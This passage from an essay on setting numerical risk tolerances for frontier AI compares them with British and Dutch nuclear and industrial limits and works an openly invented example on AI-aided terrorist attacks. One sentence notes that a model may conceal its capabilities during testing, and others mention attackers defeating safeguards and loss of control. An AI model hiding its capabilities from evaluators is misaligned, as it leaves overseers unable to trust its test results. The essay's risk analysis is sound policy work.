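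Many of the experts came from the OECD's own network, and the survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may have nudged people towards them. A parallel consultation, open to anyone who logged in, attracted 45 participants. Both exercises are useful evidence about who should choose a limit, but not about where it should be, because neither asked what yearly chance of an AI catastrophe people would tolerate.

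### Do the older cases transfer?

Around the AI Action Summit in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI developers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. An OECD blog post about the meeting, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (also the title of a paper by Koessler and colleagues), has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Some participants pointed out that AI systems are new, change constantly, have little record of past incidents and can do almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was still new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

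The reply is good as far as failure data go. HSE had no record of severe accidents in the reactors it was judging, so it relied on calculation and a rough allowance for what it could not quantify. If regulators had waited for good data, they would have had no nuclear criteria.

AI risks vary a lot in how much past evidence there is for estimating them. Cybercrime happens every day, so analysts can break real attacks into steps and estimate how much an AI model helps with each. Ziosi and colleagues describe a project that built nine risk models this way. There is far less evidence about biological attacks, and there is no relevant history for loss of control.

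A bigger difference is that an AI safeguard, unlike a valve, can fail because someone set out to defeat it. People who want to misuse a model look for its weakest safeguard and share what they find, so an analyst can't safely treat the safeguards as independent and multiply their failure rates. A model may also conceal its capabilities during testing. And users can make a released model more capable by connecting it to new tools, which is partly why OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound. Risk estimates for AI are therefore likely to stay worse than nuclear ones even when the field is older.

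The size of the exposed population is a more serious problem. British and Dutch limits on individual risk protect a fairly small number of people near a plant. If 50 people live with a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the plant will kill one of them every 200 years on average. A pandemic started with the help of AI could reach anybody. If all 8 billion people faced that same risk, 800,000 would die in an average year. Even at HSE's "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million, the toll would be 8,000 a year. Nobody chose these limits with the whole world in mind, and they can't be applied to AI unchanged.

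The lack of a licensing authority is also a large difference, but governments could create one. Behrens and Özcan point out that safety rules often arrive late. The United States adopted federal safety guidelines for its dams only in 1978, after several had failed. In Europe, the Commission can already restrict or withdraw an AI model under the AI Act, but developers don't need its permission beforehand. Elsewhere, a tolerance would mostly be a company's own promise, which it could rewrite. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, though most of the changes were small.

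AI also has no equivalent of Canvey Island, a comparable hazard that people had already debated in public. Anthropic uses COVID-19 as a yardstick for how bad a biological attack might be, but nobody agreed to tolerate COVID-19 in exchange for a benefit. In practice, developers compare their models with other developers' models, which no inquiry has judged tolerable either. The lack of a precedent matters less than it seems, because Canvey, the Thames Barrier and the Dutch dikes were all weak precedents, and an authority without one has to give some other reason for the risk limit it sets.

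Finally, people in Britain could object at public inquiries that could recommend refusal. The inquiries were weaker than they looked, but the electricity board and HSE had to answer questions in public, and Barnes obtained a stricter benchmark for new reactors.

The closest equivalent in AI to the Sizewell inquiry is outside review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had shared non-public material with METR, which is more than most objectors at Sizewell could have hoped for. However, METR could do no more than publish its disagreement, and it was reviewing whether the risk was very low, not whether the public should have to bear it.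 Most of the people who would bear it live in countries with no say over the company.

### Applying the 50-death limit to AI misuse

The severity figure in OpenAI's framework, more than 50 deaths in one incident, happens to be almost the same as the one in R2P2. Suppose a regulator applied HSE's limit of once in 5,000 years to attacks in which a terrorist group uses a particular AI model to kill at least 50 people. All the figures below are invented.

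| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Groups worldwide that seriously attempt such an attack | 10 a year |
| Share of them that would use this model | 1 in 5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds without the model | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that it succeeds with the model | 1 in 500 |

The model raises the chance of success by 1 in 1,000 for each of the two groups that use it. The frequency of attacks that would not otherwise have happened is therefore

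10 × 1/5 × (1/500 − 1/1,000) = 0.002 a year

or once in 500 years. The model is over HSE's limit by a factor of ten. But if only one group a year makes a serious attempt, the answer becomes once in 5,000 years and the model is exactly at the limit. The developer can't measure the number of groups by testing its model, and intelligence agencies may not know it either.

The company might also bring the model within the limit by using safeguards that stop nine in ten of the groups from getting any help. It would then need evidence that the safeguards work that well against determined people. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had set a measurable standard for this, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round the safeguards.

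A model's marginal risk also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models and the groups could use either. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, so its marginal risk is zero. Yet together the two models still add an attack every 500 years. HSE's limit avoids this problem because it applies to the risk from the plant itself, regardless of what neighbouring plants might do instead.

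HSE's limit has the opposite weakness because it applies to each activity separately. If twelve developers each caused attacks at the permitted rate, there would be one attack about every 400 years. The regulator would also have to decide whether the "activity" is one model or everything a company offers. Under R2P2 it would be everything a company controls on one site, so biological attacks, cyberattacks and accidents would have to share a single allowance.

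The example gets much stranger when the harm is global. "Fifty or more" includes everybody, so the criterion, read literally, would permit human extinction at a rate of 1 in 5,000 a year, or about a 2% chance per century. Hardly anyone would call that tolerable. Extending the limit along HSE's line with a slope of −1 instead gives a permitted frequency of 1 in 800 billion a year for 8 billion deaths. The Dutch line would be 80 billion times stricter still. No evidence could show that a developer met either figure. The British and Dutch criteria don't determine a limit for disasters of this size, so anyone who claims to have derived one from them has actually made their own choice.

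Irreversible harm is also hard to fit within HSE's definition of a tolerable risk as one that somebody is controlling, reviewing and reducing where possible. Regulators learned a great deal from the disasters at Flixborough, Piper Alpha and Enschede, but if people permanently lost control of an AI system, nobody could review the risk afterwards. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, has a milder version of the same problem because it can't recall them. A limit for such cases would have to be stricter than one for harms that people can recover from, but counting deaths doesn't show how much stricter.

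### Should anyone publish a number?

The example supports the view that explicit numbers would do more harm than good. One guess about terrorist groups changed the result tenfold, which a figure such as "1 in 5,000" does not show. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. A company could also pick the guesses that let its model pass. Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk limits, accept that limits may encourage artificially low estimates.

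People can also use a number to justify a decision they have already made. When HSE set its limit for workers, hardly any industry exceeded it. An AI company that chose its tolerance after building a model could easily choose one that the model already met. Once the model had passed, people might stop asking questions, as Dutch officials tended to do when a risk was below the orientation value.

These objections are strong against letting a calculated risk settle the matter but much weaker against stating a tolerance, because a company that releases a powerful model accepts some chance of disaster whether or not it writes the chance down. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a release that raises the chance of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01%. A company that calls this risk "acceptable" without publishing the figure makes the same choice as one that publishes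 it, but gives outsiders no figure to dispute. Choosing the figure before the test results arrive also makes it harder for a company to talk itself into a release.

Specific commitments make it easier for outsiders to see when a company backslides. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, which it released in August 2025, did not. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft thresholds for cyberattacks.

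As a modest first step, a developer that rates a risk as "low" could publish the range of yearly probabilities the word covers, the number of deaths it refers to, and whether the figure includes the effect of other companies' models. A range would show readers how uncertain the estimate is, as HSE did in 1988 when it gave its reactor estimate as 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. A government or a panel with public members could then say whether the upper end of the developer's range was too high.
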